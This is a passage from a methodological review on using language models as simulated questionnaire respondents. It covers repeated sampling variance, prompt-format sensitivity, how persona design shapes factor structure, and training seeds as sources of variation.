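These comparisons mix two kinds of variation, because people differ from one another and also vary from one occasion to the next. Repeatedly sampling a single prompt corresponds only to the variation between occasions. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) used the Rasch model to estimate how much a language model's answers vary in this way. The Rasch model places respondents and items on a common scale and derives the probability of each answer from the distance between the respondent's level and the item's difficulty. It therefore also implies how much a person's score should vary if they retook the test at the same level.

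They fitted the model to 6,245 Korean adults who had rated, on a four-point scale, their ability to do 14 digital tasks, seven on a computer and seven on a mobile device. Then they gave the same items to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with 1,300 personas. Each request contained one persona and one item, so answers to different items were independent given the persona, and all the covariance between items had to come from differences between personas.

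Song and Hong ran the questionnaire three times for 200 of the personas. The variance of a persona's score between runs was 0.220 on the computer items and 0.188 on the mobile items. The human-calibrated model implied variances of 0.581 and 0.556, so the language model showed about a third of the expected variance (ratios of 0.38 and 0.34).

The temperature was 1.0 and the program did not cut off unlikely tokens, so the sampling settings don't explain this. Song and Hong suggest that the reasoning the model writes before each answer may narrow the choice, but they didn't test it. They had no data on people taking the test twice, so "expected" here means expected under the Rasch model. They tested only one model and one questionnaire.

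The problem was not visible in alpha, which was 0.944 for the computer items and 0.937 for the mobile ones, close to the human values of 0.965 and 0.938. Alpha depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total score, and both had shrunk by similar proportions.

### Degenerate populations

Factor analysis can't use an item that gets the same answer in every row. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so any correlation with a constant item is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Software may drop the item or stop with an error. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports a spread of 0.00 on one question for both GPT-4o and a version of the open model Tulu 3 that the researchers had tuned on World Values Survey data, although human answers to it varied substantially. A constant item isn't always a mistake, since people also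 agree almost completely about some questions.

Nearly constant items are more dangerous because the software accepts them. Suppose two items each receive 399 answers of "4" and a single "5". The items correlate at 1 if both fives are in the same row and at about −0.003 if they are in different rows, so the placement of a single answer determines whether the items look identical or unrelated.

A model can also give the same answer to every item. If every row contains only fours, correlations can't be computed, though the average of a balanced scale still looks plausible. If some rows are all threes and others all fours, every pair of items correlates at 1 or, after reverse-keying, −1, and the usual estimation methods fail because each column repeats the others. Peereboom and colleagues had to exclude one of their three GPT models, and examinees simulated by a single model often vary too little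 as well.

Unused answer categories cause a related difficulty. In the Rasch study, people chose the lowest category for 21.5% of the computer items, compared with 0.18% for the model, which never chose it for three of the items. When Song and Hong fitted a four-category model to the simulated computer answers alone, the estimation did not converge within 2,000 iterations. Merging the two lowest categories solved this, but the same change in the human data would have put 25.8% of people at the bottom of the scale. The model seems to avoid the lowest category even when the persona calls for it. Among 25 personas described as not having used the internet in the past month, it chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer items and "not really" for 75%. People who reported no internet use in the past month chose "not at all" for 78%.

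### Checking the spread before the analysis

A researcher can find most of these problems before running any factor analysis. Entropy measures how evenly the answers to an item spread over the categories. Divided by its maximum, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

for k categories, and it runs from 0 when every answer is the same to 1 when all categories are equally common. For the example item in the temperature table, it is 0.32 at temperature 0.5, 0.68 at temperature 1 and 0.89 at temperature 2. Entropy ignores the order of the categories, so a model that splits between "1" and "5" gets the same value as one that splits between "3" and "4". The standard deviation distinguishes them.

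The researcher should also report the share of constant items and the number of rows that differ from each item's most common answer. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) adds the share of the possible score range that the data cover and the share of scores at the floor or ceiling. Song and Hong recommend reporting how often each category occurs and how many respondents give the lowest or highest answer to every item. The researcher should count invalid answers separately, as in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), whose answer parser marks any reply it cannot read as invalid or refused.

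If the model answers without reasoning first and its answer probabilities are available, those probabilities are better than any of these counts. An item whose leading answer has a probability of 0.999 has a two in three chance of giving the same answer in all 400 rows, which would make it look the same as an item with no variation. The probabilities also show how much weight falls on tokens outside the answer scale.

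### What the remedies change

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy where the interface allows it. It increases the spread but adds no information about which answers are plausible. In the limit, answers on a five-point scale have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 for every item. Jiang and colleagues tried temperature 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one, and 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Song and Hong cite a study of 18 models in which rescaling by temperature only partly corrected overconfident answers to test questions. High-temperature samples also reflect behaviour that users rarely see, and answers given in fresh contexts remain uncorrelated.

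Base models keep more variation and match divided human opinion better in *SimBench*, but they are harder to use. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports that base models give a much higher share of invalid answers and that their valid answers are more brittle, and it cautions against over-interpreting their effects. Their extra variation also doesn't necessarily match human variation. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, the models classed as unaligned varied too much on one question. Using a base model also changes what is being studied. A base model continues text as its many authors might have, so its answers reveal little about the assistant that the company built from it.

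Some researchers tune the model on human survey data instead. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the answers from two models tuned this way had larger variances than the untuned model's, closer to the human values. But the full distributions still differed significantly from the human ones on at least 21 of 22 questions, compared with 20 for the untuned model. The tuned version of Tulu 3 above was also trained on survey data and still gave a constant answer. Even when this tuning works, the rows come from a new model trained to imitate survey respondents.

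Prompts can do more than temperature to restore variation. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity of open-ended responses, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' view that developers need to act during training. A tuned model can also describe a distribution that it cannot sample from. For surveys, the most effective prompt seems to be one that asks the model how a group of people would divide among the answers. Jang and colleagues report that a single call of this kind more than halved the error against human data, compared with combining the answers of many personas.

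Asking the model for the percentage of people who would give each answer is useful for estimating survey results, but it measures the model's knowledge of people and not its own tendencies. It also produces no rows of data, because each call returns the percentages for one item and nothing links a simulated person's answers across items. The researcher could ask for the joint percentages of two items, but the resulting correlations would be the model's estimates of how people's answers are related, and a factor analysis of them would describe the model's view of human personality.

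## Paraphrased questions and changed answer formats

Rewording a prompt can change the model's answer probabilities, whereas drawing another sample does not. Rows made from prompt variants can therefore have correlated answers even when each question is asked in a fresh context. Researchers have mostly used prompt variants to check whether a model's scores are stable, but the same design produces a within-model population. Anyone who factor-analyses that population needs to know how the wordings affect the answers.

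### Building the rows

A researcher can change four parts of a questionnaire prompt while trying to keep its meaning. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) used five versions of each part, and the table gives two of the five.

| Part | One version | Another version | Same for every item in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "rate how much this statement applies to you" | "respond in a way that matches your description" | Yes |
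| Item wording | "Is talkative" | "Has a lot to say" | No |
| Answer symbols | 1 to 5 | x1 to x5 | Yes |
| Persona wording | "sometimes procrastinate on financial reviews" | "tend to delay financial tasks" | Yes |

With fresh contexts, only the parts marked "Yes" should make items covary. An instruction that makes the model agree more does so on many items at once. Item wording should add only variance specific to each item, which the factor model puts in ε, because the third paraphrase of "Is talkative" has no connection to the third paraphrase of "Worries a lot". This holds only if the researcher draws each item's wording separately. If each row uses the same version number throughout, such as version 3 of every item in row 17, each correlation rests on five arbitrary pairings, and chance alone can make it large.

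Crossing all five versions of each of the four parts gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for one persona and one item. With five personas and the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, that makes 137,500 prompts per model. Full crossing lets the analyst separate the effect of each part from the others. But 625 rows provide far less information than 625 respondents would, because they contain only five instructions and five sets of symbols. If the effects of the parts simply add up, the rows' expected answers vary along at most 16 dimensions for any model, four for each part. Alternatively, the analyst can draw a new combination for each row from a large pool of wordings. This suits factor analysis better but requires writing and checking many more variants.

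### Keeping the meaning and the keying

Researchers often have a language model draft the paraphrases, then read the drafts themselves. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, used GPT-4-Turbo to reword the items and machine translation to produce versions in nine more languages. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that Google Translate had turned "a little agree" into Korean for "hardly agree".

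An error like this can reverse the keying. If one of an item's five wordings reverses its meaning, and the model averages 4.5 on the correct wordings and 1.5 on the reversed one, this adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44 to the item's variance. In a tuned model, that would probably exceed the variance from every other source. A mistake in the answer labels is worse, because it affects every item in the row and so produces a factor. One check is to give each paraphrase to a persona written to be high on the trait and another written to be low. A sound paraphrase should keep their scores in the same order and about as far apart as the original item does.

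Smaller shifts in meaning are harder to catch. One of Schwager and colleagues' personas puts off financial reviews, but one rewording gives her "financial struggles" and "economic pressure", which could reasonably make a model rate her as more anxious. One of their instructions also includes a sample question about liking to spend time with others, which is close to an extraversion item. They concede that nobody can fully verify equivalence, but reply that the persona and item wordings, where equivalence is most disputable, changed the answers least in most cases. That reply is convincing for answer symbols, which have no personality content, but weaker for instructions, since one tells the model to match its description and another never mentions a description.

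### How far format moves the answers

Schwager and colleagues tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3, Ministral-3 and Gemma-4 families, with written reasoning switched off. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They took five personas from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. Only the choice of persona should change the scores, so the researchers call any effect of the four other parts a prompt artifact.

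The researchers read the probabilities of the five answers directly and rescaled them to add up to 1. Most models put 10% to 15% of their probability on tokens outside the scale, and two of the Ministral models put over 30% there. To compare two prompts, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times scale points moved when turning one distribution into the other. A model that always answers "3" and one that always answers "4" are 1 apart. In the earlier temperature table, the distributions at temperatures 0.5 and 2 are 0.69 apart.

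The next table gives the average distance between prompts that differ only in wording or format, for the smallest and largest model of each family.

| Model | Big Five Inventory | Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3, 3 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 |
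| Ministral-3, 14 billion | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4, E2B | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4, E4B | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Two prompts meant to be equivalent typically give answers that differ by half a point to a full point on the scale. Larger models' answers varied less in the Llama and Qwen families and more in the other two. In almost all models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the answer symbols.

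The researchers then divided up the variation for each item. From the squared distances among all 3,125 prompts they calculated a total, and a part's share is the proportion of that total that disappears when one compares only prompts with the same version of that part. The artifact share is

ASV = (sum of the four artifact shares) / (sum of the four artifact shares + persona share)

Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation, the instruction 14%, the symbols 10%, the item wording 4% and the persona wording 2%. The last four add up to 30%, so the artifact share is 30/50, or 60%, even though the persona has the largest single effect. The other half of the variation comes from combinations of these parts and doesn't enter the calculation. Schwager and colleagues found that combinations accounted for much of the variation in their data too.

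On the Big Five Inventory, the artifact share exceeded 50% for most models and most items. The persona's influence grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters some items had an artifact share above half. Schwager and colleagues called these "a critical mass of items" in the first version of the paper and used more cautious wording in the revision. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

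When Schwager and colleagues reworded some parts of the prompt for Llama-3.2-1B, its answers hardly changed. They warn that this is a failure to process those parts, not robustness. In the smallest models, the persona explained almost none of the variation in answers, and in Llama-3.2-1B the answer symbols explained most of it. Choosing models for their low sensitivity to paraphrase would therefore favour those that process the questions least.

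The authors name most of the study's limits. They left out large commercial models because their method needs the answer probabilities, so the figures may not apply to those models. The personas also contain little relevant detail. Being told to act as a 28-year-old who likes yoga, street photography and late-night coding gives a model little basis for rating "Starts quarrels with others". Personas written around the traits would raise the persona share and lower the artifact share. No people answered the reworded questionnaires, although wording and scale format affect people's answers too. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compared people with models on three wordings of the same items and reports significant differences between them, but it doesn't provide a human figure for this study's design.

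### Order, paraphrase, reasoning and history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested much larger models with a suite called PERSIST. They collected over two million answers to the same two questionnaires from 25 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, and also ran two Claude models in one experiment. In the main tests, they set the temperature to 0, asked the questions one at a time in a single conversation, and repeated the questionnaire in 250 random orders. They then calculated the standard deviation of each item's answers across those runs.

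Shuffling the questions was enough to change the scores. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. An item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if the model moves to the neighbouring answer in one run out of ten. That is modest variation for a single answer but large for a setting that was supposed to be irrelevant. As Tosato and colleagues note, order matters only when earlier answers stay in the context, so the shuffling results measure carry-over between items.

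The other changes had mixed effects:

- Paraphrase: replacing the items with 100 reworded versions, which two of the researchers had checked, made answers more variable than shuffling alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones (p = 0.24).
- Conversation history: keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made the smaller models much more variable and the larger ones more consistent.
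- Reasoning: answers varied more between runs when models reasoned in writing first, and more still when OpenAI's open models reasoned at greater length.
- Items rewritten for chatbots: changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", and similar changes throughout, left the variability about the same (p = 0.29).

The results for larger models come from only four models. A signed-rank test on four pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the test behind the reported p < 0.001 for conversation history must have treated individual questions as separate cases. The results are good evidence about those four models but only weak evidence about large models in general. Tosato and colleagues also suggest that models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, which their data don't justify because consistency improved with size.

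In most of the models whose probabilities were available, reasoning made answers vary more between runs, even though each answer became more probable given the reasoning before it. The model samples a different line of reasoning in each run, then gives a high probability to the answer that follows from it. A researcher who looks only at the final answer's probabilities in one run will therefore underestimate how much the model's answers vary between runs.

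Conversations about other things may disturb self-reports less. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character gave nearly the same self-reports at turn 18 of a conversation as at turn 6. Observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell between those turns, and fell more for personas described in text than for those given as scale values.

### Why Huang and colleagues found stable scores

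Huang and colleagues used a similar design but reached a more favourable conclusion, that GPT-3.5-Turbo's personality scores were reliable. They crossed five instructions, five item wordings, ten languages, five sets of answer symbols and two directions for the answer scale to make 2,500 settings, and ran the Big Five Inventory on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.0-Pro and LLaMA-3.1-8B at temperature 0. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they compared the average trait score in all settings that shared one feature, such as French, with the average in all other settings. The two averages differed by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons.

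These comparisons test whether average scores are stable. Each average covers at least 250 settings, so with a standard deviation of 0.4 across settings its standard error is 0.4/√250, or about 0.025. Averages can therefore agree closely even when single answer sheets differ a lot. Trait scores are also less sensitive to changes in individual items. If nine items vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.2. Tosato and colleagues measured single items across single runs, so neither kind of averaging reduced the variation they saw. Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their disagreement with Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, who found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's traits changed with the instruction but used the most frequent of several answers instead of their mean.

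The choice of models probably matters as well. In a smaller test of question order on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Huang and colleagues found no significant differences in average scores. Sandhan and colleagues also found GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo robust to question order, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were sensitive to it. Tosato and colleagues did not include any GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 model in their shuffling test.

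Huang and colleagues' own results also look less favourable when the spread of scores is considered. Across the settings, GPT-3.5-Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of about 0.4, roughly half the 0.7 to 0.9 found among people. GPT-4-Turbo's ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, so rewording the prompt changed its scores about as much as scores differ between people. If true trait values in a population had a standard deviation of 0.8, format noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 would give a reliability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80, but noise of 0.8 would give only 0.50.

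### What covariance among variants describes

A factor analysis of Huang and colleagues' 2,500 settings could still find factors even though the average differences are small. Huang and colleagues list how far GPT-3.5-Turbo's average in each language lies from its average in the other nine. Across the ten languages, these differences correlate at about 0.83 for conscientiousness and agreeableness and at −0.88 for conscientiousness and neuroticism, although none of the differences exceeds 0.14 points. An analysis of the ten language averages would therefore find a strong factor running from calm, diligent and kind to the opposite. That factor would reflect one model describing itself slightly more favourably in Spanish and French than in Japanese, perhaps because of the translations, rather than differences between ten respondents.

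The same holds for any set of prompts meant to be equivalent. Suppose one woman fills in the same questionnaire in five print layouts and rates herself as more organised and more sociable when the type is larger. The correlation would show that both answers respond to type size, not that organisation and sociability share a cause in her personality. Prompt variants are likewise repeated measures of one respondent, and the factors among them describe shared sensitivity to format.

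Repeatable answers are not enough to make a row a respondent. A wording, like a persona, tends to give similar answers each time it is used, so by that test each wording would count as a person. The difference between rows must also be one that the questionnaire is meant to measure, and the researcher chose these wordings because they should make no difference.

Sensitivity to format is sometimes worth studying in itself. A company that wants its chatbot to behave the same however users phrase a request would want to know which answers shift together when the phrasing changes. Researchers can also compare the factors found among wordings with those found among personas. If both analyses produce the same loadings, the persona factor may come from how the model handles rating scales rather than from the characters. When format is only a nuisance, Schwager and colleagues propose averaging each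 persona's answer distributions over all the variants, which would leave one adjusted row per persona. They haven't tested this, and averaging can't remove a bias that all the chosen wordings share.

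## Personas as simulated respondents

A persona should change a model's answers, whereas rewording a prompt should not. The factors in the answers depend on the choice of personas, whether written or sampled, as well as on the model.

### How researchers make personas

The simplest personas are short generic biographies. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) drew 150 at random from PersonaChat, a collection of character sketches, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer 104 items as each character. Four or five sentences about hobbies and habits vary the answers without pushing them in a direction the researcher chose. However, the characters have no recorded trait scores, so the researcher can't say whether someone who likes to remodel homes should score high on conscientiousness.

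Demographic profiles copy the attributes of real survey respondents. Petrov and colleagues made 1,000 of them from a BBC personality survey in Britain, listing attributes such as age, sex, ethnic background, education, occupation, income and number of children. The attributes come in combinations that real people have, and the researcher can compare each simulated answer sheet with the real person's. The profiles leave out personality, which demographics predict only weakly. GPT-4's answers had an alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 subscales with the biographies, but on only four with the demographic profiles. Both runs used the same model and items, a temperature of 0 and a separate call for each item, so the difference must come from the personas.

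Longer lists of demographic attributes don't reliably make personas' answers match survey data better. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) found no clear overall gain in agreement with US survey data, and in many cases a loss. Most items hardly changed, but agreement was much worse for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

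Demographic profiles also leave out the disagreement among people who share a profile. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated partisans follow the party line too closely. Raising the temperature or adding a backstory reduces this conformity only by making each character answer more randomly. With a Qwen model, the test-retest reliability of such characters was 33% to 59% of the human level. The proposed remedy is to give each character three extra predispositions, drawn at random from a fixed distribution and kept the same across questions.

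Researchers interested in personality can state a persona's traits directly. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, drew Big Five scores for 50 characters from a normal distribution with the correlations found among people. They converted each score to one of nine levels, and each level to a sentence of adjectives with intensity words such as "extremely" or "a bit". These personas differ strongly in the intended traits, and researchers can check the questionnaire scores against the targets, but the personas leave out whatever makes two equally extraverted people answer differently.

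A persona description can also consist of a real person's answers to another questionnaire. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gives models the Big Five answers of 816 Chinese participants and tests how well they reconstruct the participants' results on nine other scales, including stress and resilience. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares several amounts of input, the largest of which combines demographics with a full set of psychological measures and tests of reasoning biases. Such personas have real combinations of traits, but they include only the traits that the original questionnaire measures.

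Some researchers use famous characters as personas. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano. A well-known name brings in more attributes than a prompt could list, but this means the researcher can't fully document the persona.

### What the factors mix together

Suppose the researcher scores every persona on a number of attributes, such as age or stated extraversion, and puts one persona's scores in a column z. Suppose also that the model's expected answers depend on the attributes linearly. With everything expressed as deviations from the average, the answers are

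x = Bz + ε

B is the model's mapping from attributes to answers. It has a row for each item and a column for each attribute, and each entry is the distance that the expected answer moves when the attribute rises by one unit. The remaining variation, ε, comes from random token choice. If every answer has a fresh context, the ε of one item has no correlation with z or with the ε of any other item. Multiplying x by its own transpose and averaging over personas then gives

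Cov(x) = B S Bᵀ + Θ

where S holds the variances and covariances of the attributes and Θ is diagonal.

This has the same form as the factor model, with B in place of the loadings and S in place of the factor covariances. The model determines B and the designer of the personas determines S, but an analyst with only the answers sees just the product BSBᵀ. For any invertible matrix T, replacing B with BT and S with T⁻¹S(T⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the covariances unchanged. The answers alone therefore can't show whether two traits go together because the model connects them or because the designer did.

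The correlation between two items can depend on how the designer varies persona attributes, even when the model is the same. Suppose each item follows a different attribute with variance 1 and has error variance 0.5, so its total variance is 1.5. If the designer varies the attributes independently, the items correlate at 0. If the attributes correlate at 0.6, the items have a covariance of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

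With five such items per attribute, the correlation the designer sets between persona attributes determines how strong a general factor appears. When the attributes are independent, the first two principal components each account for 37% of the variance. When the attributes correlate at 0.6, the first component accounts for 57% and the second for 17%. An analyst might take the 57% as evidence that the model has a general factor, although it comes from the correlation built into the list of personas.

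The model can also produce correlations that the designer did not put in. Suppose the second item also depends on the first attribute, at half strength, perhaps because the model portrays sociable characters as kind. If the attributes are independent, the covariance between the items is now 0.5, their variances are 1.5 and 1.75, and their correlation is 0.31.

When the mapping is linear, the number of factors can't exceed the number of attributes varied, because B S Bᵀ can't have a higher rank than S. Okada's characters differ in five stated traits, so their answers could show at most five factors. Finding all five would mainly confirm that the descriptions had affected the answers.

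A categorical attribute counts as more than one attribute, since a choice among 28 countries amounts to 27 yes-or-no attributes. A curved relationship between an attribute and the answers can also produce extra factors. Suppose the characters differ only in age, spread evenly on both sides of 50. If two items rise steadily with age and two others are highest for the youngest and oldest characters, the two pairs don't correlate with each other, so age alone produces two factors.

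### The same attributes with different mappings

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from individual respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes of the real respondent: country, nine facts about background and circumstances, and 21 ratings of personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, one question per call. Because each simulated respondent has the same attributes as a real one, differences between the human and simulated covariances must come from how the models map attributes to answers or from variation that the attributes don't explain.

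The attributes predicted 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in people's. The simulated answers also varied along fewer dimensions. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the principal components. For 15 questions, the ratio ranges from 1, when all the questions are perfectly correlated, to 15, when none are correlated. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. These values imply a root-mean-square correlation between questions of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models. A factor analysis would therefore find stronger factors in the simulated answers, even though the simulated respondents had the same attributes as the people.

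B also depends on which attributes the prompt lists. When the prompt omitted the attribute with the most influence on GPT-5-mini's answers to a question, the second most influential attribute became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. So removing an attribute from a set of personas removes one column of B and also changes the others. Personal values influenced the models more than they influenced people, perhaps partly because they always came last in the description, right before the question.

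The same persona attributes predict answers more strongly in some models than in others. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, had nine models fill in questionnaires on life satisfaction and depression as characters whose attributes were mostly drawn independently of one another. Age, gender, occupation, income and parents' education together predicted 32% of the variance in life satisfaction for Qwen3-4B-Instruct but 8% for Mistral Small. The stated Big Five levels predicted 8% for Qwen and 15% for Mistral. For depression, the background attributes predicted none of the variance in either model, whereas the Big Five levels predicted 11% for Qwen and 27% for Mistral.

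### Unplanned attributes

A designer controls S only if they chose everything in the descriptions. When a model writes the descriptions, other attributes can change along with the intended ones, as *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) found. The study started from 826 answer sheets that GPT-4o had produced for a 24-item yes-or-no questionnaire, with six items each for extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (an older psychological term for a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour) and flattering self-description. Five models turned each sheet into a character with an age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, political orientation and location.

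The researchers then changed the psychoticism answers on every sheet to give the highest possible score, left the other answers unchanged, and had the models write the characters again. The table gives the share of characters with three attributes before and after the change.

| Model | Non-binary | LGBTQ+ | Politically progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% → 89% | 30% → 94% | 35% → 98% |
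| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% → 97% | 3% → 99% | 9% → 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.3% | 16% → 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 3% | 37% → 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 99% |

The share of atheists among Llama 3.1 70B's characters also rose from 2% to 80%, while the share of Christians fell from 61% to 0%. Maximising neuroticism had milder effects, such as raising the share of women among Claude's characters from 88% to 98%.

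Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that the models may be reproducing a harmful stereotype. Some of the political and religious shift may come from particular items, since a maximum psychoticism score requires agreeing that marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with. A model filled in the original answer sheets and all five models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or to personas based on human answers.

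A factor analysis of such a population could find a factor that combines rule-breaking with progressive politics, even though the researcher varied only psychoticism. A model could also make this association while answering, when the description doesn't mention politics. The association would then be part of B, and the researcher could not find it by reading the personas.

### Designing a set of personas

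Researchers should publish the attributes of every persona, so that anyone can calculate S. The intended correlations aren't enough, because when an intended correlation is near zero, the actual correlation among 50 randomly drawn personas differs from it by about 0.11 on average. If a model wrote the descriptions, someone has to code the unplanned attributes too. Knowing the attributes also lets researchers regress the answers on them and estimate B directly, which they can't do in studies of people because the factors behind human answers are unobserved.

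Varying the attributes independently makes S diagonal, so any correlation between items that follow different attributes must come from B. Crossing three levels of each of five traits gives 3⁵ = 243 characters, with zero correlation between every pair of traits. However, some of the characters are implausible. De Duro and colleagues drew age (20 to 85) and occupation (employed, unemployed or student) independently, which allows 85-year-old students. Amidei and colleagues cite evidence that models' answers become distorted when a character combines traits that rarely occur together. Independent attributes are better for studying the model's mapping, while profiles from survey records are better for predicting a human population.

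Comparing two persona sets can test whether the factors depend on the designer's choices. The sets should list the same attributes in the same format and differ only in how the attributes correlate. Under a linear mapping, the factor correlations should then change while the loadings stay the same. If the loadings change too, the mapping depends on the combination of attributes. Petrov's biographies and demographic profiles can't be used for this test because they contain different attributes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses five levels of detail, starting from a generic Lithuanian employee with no demographics. This shows how much the added information matters, but it changes z, S and B together.

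Every persona should also answer under several prompt wordings. If each persona has only one wording, the effects of wording become part of the differences between personas, and no later analysis can separate them. The error could be large, since Schwager and colleagues found that wording and format explained more of the variation than the persona did for most models and items.

The researcher should check whether the persona text repeats the questionnaire. One character in *The Personality Trap* "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", and a questionnaire item asks, "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" If each persona restates all of its source's answers, B copies each answer across, S is the covariance table of the original answer sheets, and the factor analysis returns the factors of those sheets regardless of the model. The extraversion scale had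 an alpha of 0.98 on the original sheets and 0.95 to 1.00 when the characters answered it again, so the high alpha is weak evidence about the models that played the characters.

One check is to repeat the analysis without the items that the persona text restates. De Duro and colleagues similarly left each character's assigned level of depression, anxiety or stress out of their predictors, because it was a coarse version of the score they wanted to predict. A second questionnaire is a weaker check because its items may closely resemble those in the first. In *The Personality Trap*, extraversion scores from two questionnaires correlated at 0.94 or more in every model, but one asks "Are you a talkative person?" and the other includes the item "Is talkative".

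## Training seeds and checkpoints as respondents

Repeated sampling, prompt variants and personas all leave a model's weights unchanged. A researcher who can train models can also create respondents with different weights in two ways. The first is to run the same training recipe several times with different seeds, which keeps the architecture, training text and number of steps constant but varies the initial weights, the order of the text or both. The second is to save checkpoints during a single run, so the respondents differ only in how much training they have had. Either way, the researcher can question each respondent again because its weights are saved.

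### What a new seed changes

Most published results about language models come from one trained copy. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call such a copy an artifact and distinguish it from the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained 25 copies of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and varied only the initial weights and the data order. The copies' accuracy at working out whom a pronoun referred to was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. Their gender bias varied far more. The bias score, which is the correlation between a model's gender associations for 60 occupations and the actual gender balance in those occupations, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed.

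McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found the same contrast in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using seeds that affected only fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object (if the doctor visited the lawyer, did the lawyer visit the doctor?), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

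These 100 models may fall into two types rather than along a continuum. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words in separate basins, which are regions of low error separated by higher error. A factor analysis of such a mixture would find a factor, because all the items on which the two groups differ would correlate with one another. The "trait" would be group membership, but it could not be identified as such from the loadings.

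Recent results are mixed on how much the training seed changes the scores of larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from three seeds, and their average scores across tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, were 1.6 points apart. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model from five seeds, with a mean score of 0.154 and a standard deviation of 0.004. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model varied greatly on most benchmarks, even when the data order was the same. Fine-tuning can add more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores differed between runs by about twice the 3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*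 (2025) fine-tuned models from three seeds, and their scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more than their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam.

### Disagreement without covariance

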